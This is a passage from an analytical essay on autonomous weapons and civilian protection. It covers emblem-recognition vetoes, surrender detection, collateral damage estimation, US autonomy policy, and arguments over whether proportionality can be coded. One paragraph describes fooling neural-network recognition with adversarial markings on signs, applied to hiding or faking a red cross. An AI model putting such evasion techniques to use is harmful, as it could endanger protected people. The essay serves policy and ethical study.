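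| | Software aborts | Software does not abort |
|---|---|---|
| Target is protected | The attack is averted | The attack goes ahead, as it would have without the software |
| Target is lawful | The attack is lost | The attack goes ahead as ordered |

The only new risk is that the software will mistakenly block an attack. This can be serious, because the target may be a gun firing on a village or on the attacker's own troops. But the software cannot start an attack, so a recognition error never leads it to select a victim.

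Suppose an aircrew fires a missile at a truck that an informant says is full of shells. The enemy's medical service drives the same model. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024) point out in *A next-generation protective emblem* that a small painted emblem may be all that distinguishes the medical version of a shared vehicle. The missile flies at 250 metres a second. Four seconds before impact, its software draws a box around the truck and a smaller box around a red cross. Because the smaller box is inside the larger one, the software treats the cross as painted on the truck. The target data gave no reason to expect a cross, so the missile turns away.

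Suppose a crew is about to fire a missile at a truck that an informant says is carrying shells, and the software blocks the strike if it detects a red cross on the truck. If the informant was wrong and the truck is an ambulance, the software saves it. If the truck is carrying shells under a false cross, the software blocks the strike and the enemy keeps the shells. If dust hides the cross, the missile hits the truck, as it would have without the software. If the truck has no cross but a family is walking past it, the software doesn't intervene, because the crew is responsible for weighing the danger to the family.

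After a veto, the missile still has to land somewhere empty, or the veto could kill someone whom the original attack would have spared. If the missile can turn at 25 metres per second squared (about 2.5 g), it can move its point of impact 200 metres to one side in four seconds. If the software recognises the cross only 300 metres out, the missile has 1.2 seconds and can shift by just 18 metres, which for many warheads would still endanger the people in the truck. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a missile might destroy itself in flight instead, though the debris would still fall on whatever is below.

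The software also addresses only part of the problem. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, the vast majority of which resulted from human error. People had either missed signs that civilians were present or mistaken civilians for fighters. Most civilians wear no emblem, and even marked aid workers may use markings that the software has not learned. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of World Central Kitchen, a food charity whose logo is not one of the Geneva emblems. Software trained only on those emblems would not have aborted the strike.

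### If people check less carefully

The safety-net argument assumes that people take as much care as they did before. They may take less if they know the weapon will do some checking for them.

Suppose 100 protected objects come up as proposed targets. Staff catch 90 of them and miss 10. The software catches six of those 10, so four protected objects are hit instead of 10. Now suppose the staff relax and catch only 75. The software catches the same proportion of the 25 they miss, which is 15, and 10 protected objects are hit, exactly as many as before anyone installed it. If the staff relax any further, the device does net harm. In general it helps only while

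h′ × d < h

where *h* is the share of protected objects that people missed before they had the device, *h′* is the share they miss now, and *d* is the share of those misses that the software misses too.

The result depends heavily on *d*, which will be high if the software and the staff miss the same things. Many military sensors work in infrared, where a coloured cross may not stand out. CNA, an American research organisation, gives this as a reason to add automatic recognition, but software that reads the same infrared picture may miss the cross too. If the software caught only two of every 10 objects that people missed, the benefit would disappear if the staff's catch fell from 90 to 87. A separate daylight camera or a stored list of hospital coordinates would help more, because it would fail at different times.

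The main danger is what psychologists call an omission error, in which someone fails to act because an automated system gives no warning. A screen that labels protected objects makes this error more likely, since an operator can take a missing label as clearance to fire. A veto that works only after launch gives the crew no such signal, which is a good reason to prefer Galliott and Scholz's version, although commanders would still know the veto existed.

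*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the effect of on-screen labels. In this Australian study, run in 2024, trainee officers watched 20-second videos in which a stranger came near their colleagues, and chose whether to shoot or hold fire. Some videos had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference, either to the 54 trainees who watched clear footage or to another 27 who watched a darker, blurred version. In one comparison from the clear footage, the trainees decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones.

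These results are mildly reassuring about over-reliance but discouraging about whether labels will prevent mistakes. Trainees often shot a man holding an oddly shaped camera. A veto would not depend on whether the operator paid attention to a label.

But the study is a poor test of complacency. Wrong labels were as common as correct ones across all the videos, and many trainees said they had stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. People are more likely to relax around a device that has been right for months. The trainees also had plenty of time to decide, none of the videos tested a protected emblem, and a group of 27 is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

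### False crosses and feigned surrender

An enemy who knows that missiles avoid red crosses has a reason to paint one on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal. Article 37 of the Protocol forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming protection, and Article 38 bans improper use of the emblem. They also argue that false crosses could expose the enemy, because an army could compare the crosses it sees with the Red Cross's records and investigate any that do not match.

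Proponents' most practical answer to false emblems is that the missile should abort only when it detects an *unexpected* emblem. If the targeting staff have already established that a cross is false, they record this in the target data and the missile does not abort. The missile also logs its actions so that investigators can review them later.

Letting staff mark an ambulance's cross as expected allows a strike on a known fake, but it also lets them switch off the protection. If they wrongly believe that a real ambulance is carrying shells, they will mark its cross as expected and the missile will hit it. The veto therefore works best against oversights. It offers little protection against a confident mistake and none against a commander who wants to hit the ambulance.

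Hinck and colleagues, who work mostly at German military institutions, think automatic recognition would make cheating more tempting, because a successful fake would stop a weapon outright. Referring doubtful cases to a human would not fully solve this, since even a pause gives the defenders time to shoot the weapon down. They propose electronic emblems with digital certificates, like those that let a web browser verify a site. A hospital would transmit a radar signal, the weapon would check the hospital's code and position against a database, and a short-range radio tag would confirm the match. A neutral body such as the ICRC could revoke the certificate of anyone who misused it. The scheme would require states to refit or retire their weapons.

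Surrender is harder to authenticate because a surrendering soldier has no certificate to present. Fighters could learn which postures the software recognizes as surrender and adopt them until the drone leaves. Devitt and colleagues suggest checking for a sequence instead of a pose: a person holds a gun, drops it, and then stands apart from it with raised hands. That would defeat the simplest fakes, though a fighter could still pick the gun up again. Human soldiers face the same trick but can grow suspicious after the first time, whereas it will keep working on every copy of the software until someone updates it.

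Just Security answers the misuse objection by arguing that an enemy's crime does not cancel the attacker's duty to protect civilians. This is legally correct, but if false red crosses became common, armies would be tempted to disable the software, which would leave real medics without its protection.

An attacker could also fool the recognition software. In one experiment, researchers put markings that looked like wear and tear on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a speed-limit sign every time. The same method might hide a real red cross from a missile, or make the missile detect one where a person would see none. Galliott and Scholz cited a second team, which found that the altered signs did not fool a detector, a program that has to find the sign in a whole scene. The first team had cropped its pictures by hand, which made the network easier to fool. Galliott and Scholz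 conceded that the question needed more research. They wanted the code and images made public so that others could find the flaws, though attackers could study them too. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues still listed this kind of tampering as a weakness in 2026.

### From proposal to product

No-fire zones are the simplest part of the idea, and related software already exists for targeting staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from the American software company Palantir that searches the area around a proposed target for places on the No Strike List, the US military's record of protected sites. The user chooses the search radius and how many times to run the check. The tool gives people information before an attack and is not part of the weapon itself. The list can also be out of date.

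Automatic checks matter most when people are in a hurry. In 2015 an American air attack destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. According to Devitt and colleagues, the hospital was on the No Strike List, but the attack was launched at short notice to defend troops on the ground. An automatic location check before every shot might have stopped the attack.

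Guha and Galliott (2021), in *Interpreting the Signs*, warn that warring parties follow the United Nations' list of protected sites only voluntarily and could use it to find hospitals to attack. They also criticise earlier technical proposals, including the one Galliott made with Scholz, for paying too little attention to how militaries choose targets. They propose marking protected sites with machine-readable QR codes instead.

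Devitt and colleagues published examples in which standard detection software picked out red cross emblems on tents and trucks. In trials of surrender detection by two Australian firms, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, software identified a person with a white flag and people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. These selected examples show that recognition is possible, but not how often it fails.

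The best-known product is Athena AI, from a Brisbane company of the same name. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how Athena's developers built on Galliott and Scholz's proposal from 2018 onwards. Bornstein runs the company and Scholz co-wrote the paper, so this is the developers' and funders' own account. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios for the team, and workshops with lawyers and philosophers produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The software flags protected symbols, non-combatants, injuries and signs of surrender. It only alerts an operator, who can ignore the warning, so it is a decision-support system without the veto that defined the original idea.

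Roberson and colleagues write that Athena identifies civilians and protected objects "quickly and accurately", but they give no error rates and describe independent evaluation as part of continuing tests. A sales sheet from Athena AI (2023) lists the Australian Army's headquarters as a customer and mentions independent reviews by government scientists and Deakin University. The customer list doesn't establish that soldiers have used the product in combat, and we can't infer what the reviews found from the fact that they took place. The experiments with trainee officers didn't test Athena's accuracy either, because the researchers added the labels to the videos themselves to imitate software like Athena's.

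## The case that guided weapons and damage estimates already protect civilians

Galliott and Scholz wanted to add a check to weapons that people aim. The American government has argued that the accuracy of weapons already in service protects civilians, and that more automation would protect more of them. Its 2018 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, lists five ways this can happen and urges states to encourage the technology instead of banning it.

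The argument begins with military self-interest. Shells that hit the wrong building are wasted, and an army that flattens a city may have to help rebuild it. According to the paper, American commanders in Iraq tried to limit damage to infrastructure held by terrorist groups for this reason. If restraint is usually efficient, Matthias was too quick to assume that an army's wish to win works against any limit on its weapons. But restraint is not always efficient, because an army that waits for a street to empty may lose its target.

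### Ways a weapon can spare civilians

The simplest devices make a weapon harmless once it is no longer useful. A mine can disarm itself after a set time, so that a farmer does not step on a live one years later. Some anti-aircraft shells destroy themselves in the air if they miss, which keeps them from falling on a town. Army engineers have also worked on heavy machine-gun bullets that break up after a certain distance. None of this needs artificial intelligence. A Hague treaty of 1907 already called for naval mines that become harmless after serving their purpose.

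Software can also help commanders notice civilians. Drones record more video than analysts have time to watch, and the American military was already using AI to pick out objects of interest in the footage. The United States suggested that such tools could help commanders spot hospitals, cultural sites and people they would otherwise have missed. A commander who learns that a family is in a courtyard has to include them in the estimate of civilian harm. But the same tools can also find more targets, so the benefit to civilians depends partly on what analysts use them to look for.

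Guidance is the most familiar part of the case. Many missiles lock on after launch. A person fires at a chosen target, and the missile then uses its own sensors to find it and steer towards it. The paper's example is the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in the Vietnam War. American aircraft attacked it for seven years, with hundreds of sorties and bombs, before a handful of new laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

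A rough calculation shows why people living near a bridge should care. If each bomb has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, the number needed for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p).

If an unguided bomb hits its target 2 per cent of the time, an air force needs 114 bombs for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, and about 112 of them will miss. If a guided bomb hits 80 per cent of the time, two are enough.

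Thanh Hoa is good evidence for guidance but weak evidence for autonomy. Aircrew pointed a laser at the bridge and the bombs followed it. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons excludes munitions that an operator guides by laser. Nobody doubted what the target was, so the bombs solved a problem of accuracy but did nothing to improve identification. The CBU-105, which the United States also cites, is closer to an autonomous weapon. It releases smaller munitions whose sensors search for individual tanks and armoured vehicles, whereas older cluster bombs scattered explosives over an area.

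Accuracy also allows a smaller warhead, because a bomb that lands within a metre or two does not need a wide blast to make up for a miss. The paper describes a guided bomb weighing about 200 pounds and a missile meant to deliver a 10-pound warhead within one metre of its target, both then in development. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive. A bomb with a tenth of the explosive therefore produces that pressure out to about 46 per cent of the distance, over about a fifth of the area. This scaling does not apply to fragments, which can kill much farther out.

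Troops under fire have little time to check who else is in a house before they shoot back. A robot that scouts ahead of a patrol can draw the first shots in a soldier's place. This is close to Arkin's argument about the checkpoint, except that people can still decide whether to fire. Other systems locate the attacker. One uses microphones to find the source of gunfire in less than a second, and a radar can trace a mortar shell back to the tube that fired it. Automatic guns that shoot down incoming rockets give a commander time to consider how to respond. These are good reasons to expect fewer panicked mistakes, although locating a gunman by sound does not show whether there are children in the house with him.

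The United States says experience has shown that "smart" weapons reduce the risk to civilians, but its examples concern accuracy, warhead size and speed, and it gives no counts of civilian deaths. An air force that needs fewer bombs for each target may attack more targets, so a lower risk to civilians in each strike does not necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths over a whole war.

### How planners estimate civilian deaths

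The remaining item on the American list is better forecasting. Collateral damage estimation is the procedure by which military staff predict civilian deaths and damage before a strike. The United States reported that software had cut the work from hours or days to minutes, so planners can repeat an estimate when the situation changes. In outline, they go through these steps:

1. They fix the target's location and establish its function, including whether civilians use the building too and whether it is on a list of protected sites.
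2. They draw a circle around the aim point. Its radius comes from data on how far the weapon's blast and fragments cause harm, with an allowance for the weapon's usual error.
3. They estimate how many civilians are inside the circle, using the size and type of each building and the time of day, and then how many would die.
4. They look for ways to reduce that number. They can choose a smaller weapon, a delayed fuse that makes the bomb explode inside the building or underground, a different angle of attack, or a different hour.
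5. They compare the result with the non-combatant casualty value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority.

In this invented example, a militia assembles rockets in a workshop where a civilian caretaker lives in the back room. A furniture showroom stands 25 metres to the west and a block of flats 60 metres to the east. The showroom holds 12 people in the afternoon and none at night, while the flats hold 12 in the afternoon and 40 at night. The planners count everyone in a building if any part of it lies inside the circle. They assume that everyone in the workshop will die, along with a quarter of the people counted in the other buildings. The local commander may approve strikes with up to two expected civilian deaths.

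| Plan | Civilians inside the circle | Expected deaths | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb (100-metre radius), afternoon | 12 in the showroom, 12 in the flats, the caretaker | 7 | Higher authority |
| Large bomb, night | 40 in the flats, the caretaker | 11 | Higher authority |
| Small bomb with delayed fuse (30-metre radius), afternoon | 12 in the showroom, the caretaker | 4 | Higher authority |
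| Small bomb with delayed fuse, night | The caretaker | 1 | Local commander |

Waiting until night makes the large bomb more dangerous and the small one less so, so planners have to consider weapon and timing together. The angle also matters, because if the pilot approaches from the north, a bomb that falls short or long will land in the street rather than on the showroom or the flats. Planners who consider all these options search more thoroughly than Arkin's prototype, which accepted the first tolerable weapon and could not consider waiting.

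The local commander may approve the last plan, but he still has to judge whether destroying the workshop justifies killing the caretaker. He might also ask whether the caretaker spends any nights elsewhere. The non-combatant casualty value only determines who makes the decision. A strike expected to kill one person can be disproportionate if the target hardly matters, even though a strike expected to kill seven can be lawful if the target matters a great deal. The procedure itself doesn't keep the value low either, and Israel's thresholds in Gaza were reportedly far higher than two.

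At its best, the procedure makes planners look for the caretaker. It also records what they expected, gives them a reason to try a smaller bomb, and brings in a senior officer when the likely harm is high. Few soldiers returning fire in a street can take any of these steps.

### What the estimate leaves out

Some of the gaps come from relying on averages. A typical figure for a block of flats will be wrong if three displaced families moved in last week, and it does not include people walking past. The circle also applies only to a weapon that works, so a bomb with a broken fin may land well outside it. In this example the rockets in the workshop could explode too, and data on the bomb alone would not cover that blast.

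A much larger gap arises if the planners have misidentified the target. The estimate assumes they have identified it correctly, so it counts nobody in the workshop except the caretaker. If nine other men are working there on the night of the strike and turn out to be carpenters, the bomb kills ten civilians while the estimate is still one, even though the planners may have made no mistake in their arithmetic.

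They could include their doubt in the estimate. If *c* is the usual estimate, *q* the chance that they have misidentified the target, and *n* the number of people they have counted as fighters, the expected number of civilian deaths is

c + q × n.

With a 10 per cent chance of error, the estimate for the night strike rises from 1 to 1.9. With a 20 per cent chance, it rises to 2.8, and the local commander could no longer approve the strike himself. Planners normally must identify the target before they begin the estimate, so the number the commander sees leaves out any remaining doubt about the identification. Faster software does not correct this and may make the number look more certain than it is.

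### Does the law require a weapon to distinguish?

Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that the rule of distinction binds the people who attack, not their equipment. His article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026) responds to the common objection that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people, which he says misunderstands the rule. A bomb cannot tell people apart, but dropping one on a military objective is lawful if the attacker takes the necessary precautions and the expected harm is not excessive. Wood credits the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt with a similar argument in 2012.

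On this view, critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal that no other weapon has to meet. The proper standard is whether a commander knows a system's strengths and weaknesses and uses it only where its likely mistakes are acceptable. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for a tank may be fine in an empty desert but unlawful beside a building site.

Nathan Wood also points out that the usual definition of autonomous weapons covers some that navies and air forces have used for decades, such as ships' guns that automatically shoot down missiles. Most autonomous weapons in use or development attack objects. An incoming missile is always a military object, and a warship is easy to tell from a ferry. In wars between states, soldiers usually wear uniforms too, so the first step in identifying a target is often to recognise a shape or a pattern.

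He makes a similar case about people who are hors de combat. A soldier has to express his surrender clearly, with recognised signs such as raised hands or a white flag, and engineers can train software to detect those. A machine would therefore not need to read the soldier's intentions, as some critics argue it would. Under the law, an infantryman in a trench should notice more about the wounded than the pilot of a fast jet, because the infantryman can hear a man screaming and the pilot cannot.

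Fighters are harder to identify in civil wars because they may look like everybody else. Nathan Wood proposes that the machine treat people as civilians until they do something hostile that it can recognise, such as pointing a rifle at soldiers. He accepts that the machine would miss a lookout or a man who directs mortar fire by phone, but this kind of mistake favours civilians.

His main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside as secretaries and cleaners, and he assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building and might harm people in the offices next door. A small armed drone would go in and shoot the soldiers, whom it identifies by their uniforms. It would also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He concludes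 that the drone is lawful if the bomb is, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm would normally require the commander to use the drone.

The obvious objection is that the bomb kills the secretary because she is near the target, whereas the drone selects and shoots her. Nathan Wood answers that only people carry out attacks in the legal sense. On his account, the commander has directed one attack at the command centre, and the drone executes a process whose errors the commander can predict. The disagreement is therefore about what counts as the attack. The secretary's death is incidental harm if the attack is the whole mission, but if each selection and shot is a separate attack, the drone is aimed at a civilian, although nobody intended that. The secretary is better off with a weapon that kills four people in her building than with one that kills all ten, which gives Wood's conclusion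 considerable support however lawyers define an attack.

The example also allows a precaution that he overlooks. The drone finds the soldiers by their uniforms and kills the civilian cleaners because it also searches for weapons. If uniforms alone are enough to find every soldier, as he assumes, the commander could switch off the weapons search and spare the cleaners without any military disadvantage. If that is feasible, using the drone as he describes would be unlawful.

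His comparison also depends on knowing the error rate. A commander can choose sensibly between ten deaths and four, but not if the drone might kill four people in one building and 40 in the next. Nathan Wood limits his claim to weapons that work reliably, and says that a system without limits of time and place could endanger large areas. He adds that an autonomous weapon must have some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless it is used in a way that cannot harm them, such as a single strike. His argument defeats the claim that distinction rules out every autonomous weapon, but it does not show how many would be reliable enough to use near civilians.

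### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 policy. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this does not mean manual control of the weapon, and that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new directive missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the old one.

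The directive is more specific about engineering. It requires the military to test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. The directive also requires controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and a legal review before the weapon enters service. It does not require anything like Arkin's governor. It aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and explicitly states that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

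Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from these senior reviews:

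- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles;
- systems that use certain non-lethal means against objects.

Missiles that lock on after launch usually count as semi-autonomous if crews use them so that only the chosen target is likely to be in view when the sensor switches on. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must notify Congress of any waiver, and must report changes to the directive within 30 days.

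The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The department does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to what the policy requires. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

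A revision could take effect with little publicity. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine but did not release it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the new edition describes a future shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor it. It also says that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement describes current practice, which the directive would allow the department to change.

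The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and that some projects were still at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had hired three of the ten people it was allowed to hire.

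## The case that the law of war cannot be written as code

American policy requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Several critics of autonomous weapons go further. They think the law of war depends on judgements that no programmer could build into a weapon, whether through a governor like Arkin's or any other software. Few of them set the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

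1. The rules on distinction and proportionality use terms that nobody can define exactly enough for a computer to test.
2. Software can apply a term only if somebody has defined it that exactly.
3. An attack is lawful only if whatever selects the target applies the rules itself.
4. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot attack lawfully.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

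Critics often combine this argument with the claims that present machines are not good enough and that letting a machine kill people would be wrong even if it never broke the law. The three claims need different evidence. Better sensors cannot help if the law is impossible to code in principle. Newer software may resolve a complaint about present technology, and the moral claim does not depend on error rates. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, combined two of the claims in 2008, when he wrote that proportionality requires human judgement because no sensor could help a robot to decide it. The lack of a sensor is a technological gap that later work might close, but the need for human judgement might be permanent.

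In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, collects and disputes many such remarks, including Sharkey's. He argues that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law better than soldiers do.

### Defining a civilian

Sharkey's best-known argument is that Article 50 doesn't give programmers the specification of "civilian" they would need to write software that recognises one. It defines a civilian only by what the person is not.

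A negative definition is not hard to program in itself. An odd number is a whole number that two does not divide, and any computer can test for that. For people, a test might read

Attack only if (U OR H) AND NOT S

where U means that the person wears an enemy uniform, H that he is committing a hostile act, and S that he has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. Nothing here defines a civilian. The software simply spares everybody who fails the test, which also fits the rule that an attacker must presume civilian status in case of doubt.

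The positive terms, above all H, are the difficult ones. Sharkey wrote that in a war against fighters without uniforms, knowing whom to kill depends on understanding other people's intentions and likely behaviour, and that humans understand each other in a way that machines cannot. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that a soldier judges intentions partly from emotions, which he can do only because he has emotions himself. Its example is a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

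Heller replies that the law mostly concerns what people do, not what they intend. A civilian who fires at soldiers, marks targets for them or carries ammunition to the front line is taking a direct part in the fighting whatever his motives. If the guns are visibly toys, the soldier may not shoot even if the children hate him and would kill him if they could. If the guns look real but the mother shouts "stop playing", recognising the game depends on understanding her words, and a machine may know her language when the soldier does not. Heller concedes that a human would be better at recognising the game if the guns look real and she shouts nothing so clear.

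His reply removes much of the need to infer motives, but objective facts are not always visible. Suppose a man carries a crate towards a trench. His motives are irrelevant, but whether the crate holds shells or bread matters a great deal, and a camera may not be able to show which. A soldier has the same problem, though the soldier may know that the man is the village baker.

The second premise suited software like Arkin's, in which people write out a condition for each rule, but it is weaker now that engineers train software on labelled examples. A program can learn to pick out raised hands without anybody defining them, though somebody still has to label the examples correctly. People largely agree about which photographs show a surrender, so the method is promising there, although recognition errors remain. An army that trains its software this way also gives up an advantage that Arkin's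 side claimed for coded rules, which is that anyone can read them.

### Weighing lives against military advantage

Labels for proportionality are much harder to find. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that a proportionality decision requires a person to weigh civilian and combatant lives against military objectives, and that "none of these are fixed values". On his account, the moral judgement partly sets the values, so a programmer cannot look them up beforehand. Human Rights Watch has argued that proportionality is an even greater obstacle than distinction. Heller notes that the legal scholar Jarna Petman rejected a tariff of permitted civilian deaths, such as one for each combatant killed, two for a unit commander and three for a tank.

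Military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit. A computer can compare 12 kilograms with 9 because both are weights. Civilian harm alone includes deaths, injuries and damaged buildings, while military advantage may consist of ground taken, time gained or supplies destroyed. Jeroen van den Boogaard, a Dutch expert on the law of war, gives the example of weighing vital civilian infrastructure against one enemy tank with four soldiers inside.

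Suppose that destroying a bridge would delay the enemy by 12 hours and kill six civilians. A programmer could write

Attack only if H ≤ k × A

where H is the number of expected civilian deaths, A the delay in hours, and k the number of deaths that an hour's delay can justify. If k is 0.4, the limit is 4.8 deaths and the software forbids the attack. If k is 0.6, the limit is 7.2 and the software permits it. The multiplication is trivial, but neither the Protocol nor any sensor supplies k. Arkin's prototype needed a similar exchange rate, which its designers hid in the cells of a table.

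Elliot Winter, a lawyer who is more hopeful about autonomous weapons, proposes measuring both sides in lives by comparing the civilians an attack would kill or injure with the people it would save. This provides a common unit, but somebody has to forecast how many lives the capture of a hill will save three weeks later. It also leaves "excessive" undefined. If a strike would kill six civilians and save five soldiers, the harm is greater than the gain, but the Protocol prohibits excessive harm, not all harm that exceeds the gain, so the software would still need a ratio at which harm becomes excessive.

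None of this proves that a machine could never apply the rule. Courts have no common unit for money and a lost leg, yet some legal systems publish compensation tables that clerks apply. The lack of a common unit shows that somebody has to choose an exchange rate and that the choice is a moral one. To show that software could never apply the rule, critics must also show that no rate chosen in advance would fit every case.

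The military value of a target can change within hours, which gives critics a good argument that the law of war cannot be written as code. Suppose that at six in the morning the enemy's only reserve of tanks is about to cross a bridge, so destroying the bridge would be a major gain. By nine the tanks are across, and the gain is small. By eleven the attacker's own troops are advancing and need the bridge. Six refugees are on it all three times. A drone circling above would record much the same picture throughout, because the facts that changed are in the plans and reports at headquarters. If the drone took off at six with the bridge stored as a top-priority target, its instructions would be out of date within three hours.

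Headquarters could send updates unless the enemy jams the radio. Heller also points out that civilians can arrive, and circumstances can change, during a cruise missile's flight, which may take 15 minutes. But much more can change in six hours, so the comparison supports limiting how long a weapon may search.

Heller accepts that machines will struggle to assess military advantage in some settings, but he lists others in which little assessment is needed. A system that shoots down missiles, or a torpedo hunting a submarine far from shipping, may endanger no civilians. If the target is someone like Osama bin Laden, he says, only massive civilian harm would be excessive. This last example doesn't really help his case, because people have assigned the target's enormous value in advance and would still have to tell the software what counts as massive.

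He also argues that a tiny drone carrying three grams of explosive, aimed at one enemy commander's forehead, would always be proportionate because the expected civilian harm would be zero. That holds only if the drone never mistakes a civilian for a commander. If 5 per cent of the people it identified as commanders were civilians, a thousand attacks would kill about 50 civilians, however small the charge.

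The American military lawyer Michael Schmitt, who defends autonomous weapons, wrote in 2013 that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future. That was a forecast about technology, and language models can now discuss a bridge's military value fluently. Somebody would still have to decide how many lives the bridge is worth, or trust the models to decide. Experiments on whether experts agree about such cases are relevant to how anyone could check the answer.

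### Who has to apply the rules

The third premise is the weakest. Nathan Wood argues about distinction that the law binds the people who attack, not their equipment. By the same reasoning, a commander could apply the proportionality rule to a drone's whole mission before launch. The ICRC, which wants strict new rules, accepts much of this. Its delegate told the Geneva talks that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon. The delegate said people must control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United Nations' transcript of the debate.

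This defeats the general argument but not a narrower one. If nobody can code the proportionality judgement, a person has to make it, and they can do so only if they can foresee roughly what the weapon will encounter. That may be possible for an anti-tank weapon that searches two square kilometres of desert for 20 minutes, but not for one that searches a province for a week. The difficulty of coding proportionality is therefore a reason to limit autonomous weapons and to doubt that a governor could replace those limits.

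Heller argues instead that a weapon has to comply with the law at least as well as a human soldier, but need not understand what it is doing. His best example is surrender. Like Nathan Wood, he argues that only a recognised signal counts, so a soldier who raises his hands is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick. The accepted signal for an aircrew is to waggle the wings and, if possible, open the cockpit, while a warship ceases fire and lowers its flag.

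The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that signals of surrender vary between places and between kinds of unit, and that a machine would also have to spot false ones. Heller answers that false surrenders fool people too. If soldiers could generally see through them, he argues, fighters would long ago have stopped taking the risk of putting down their weapons to stage one. But the trick could work often enough to be worth trying even if people saw through it twice as often as software does.

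Heller's wider complaint is that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and always acts on his conclusions. Humans can make the right decision, but they may not. To spare the children with realistic guns, the soldier has to see that the mother is afraid rather than angry, recognise that the children are playing, infer that nobody is attacking him, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. Heller asks readers to imagine that this soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and is terrified of dying.

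This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that a human presence guarantees lawful conduct, and it agrees with Arkin's evidence about angry and grieving troops. It works less well for proportionality, because air strikes are usually planned by staff officers rather than exhausted recruits. These officers often have hours to spare and a lawyer to consult, and a governor would have to match their judgement. Heller is right that the test is vague enough for many military lawyers to doubt whether soldiers can apply it either. But if people and machines both apply it badly, we still don't know which does worse, and a person can at least explain his decision to a court.

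### Acting for the right reasons

The American philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The first is that nobody can reduce morality to a list of rules. They argue that however long the list, following it will sometimes be plainly wrong, and that a person with good judgement will notice this when a machine would not.

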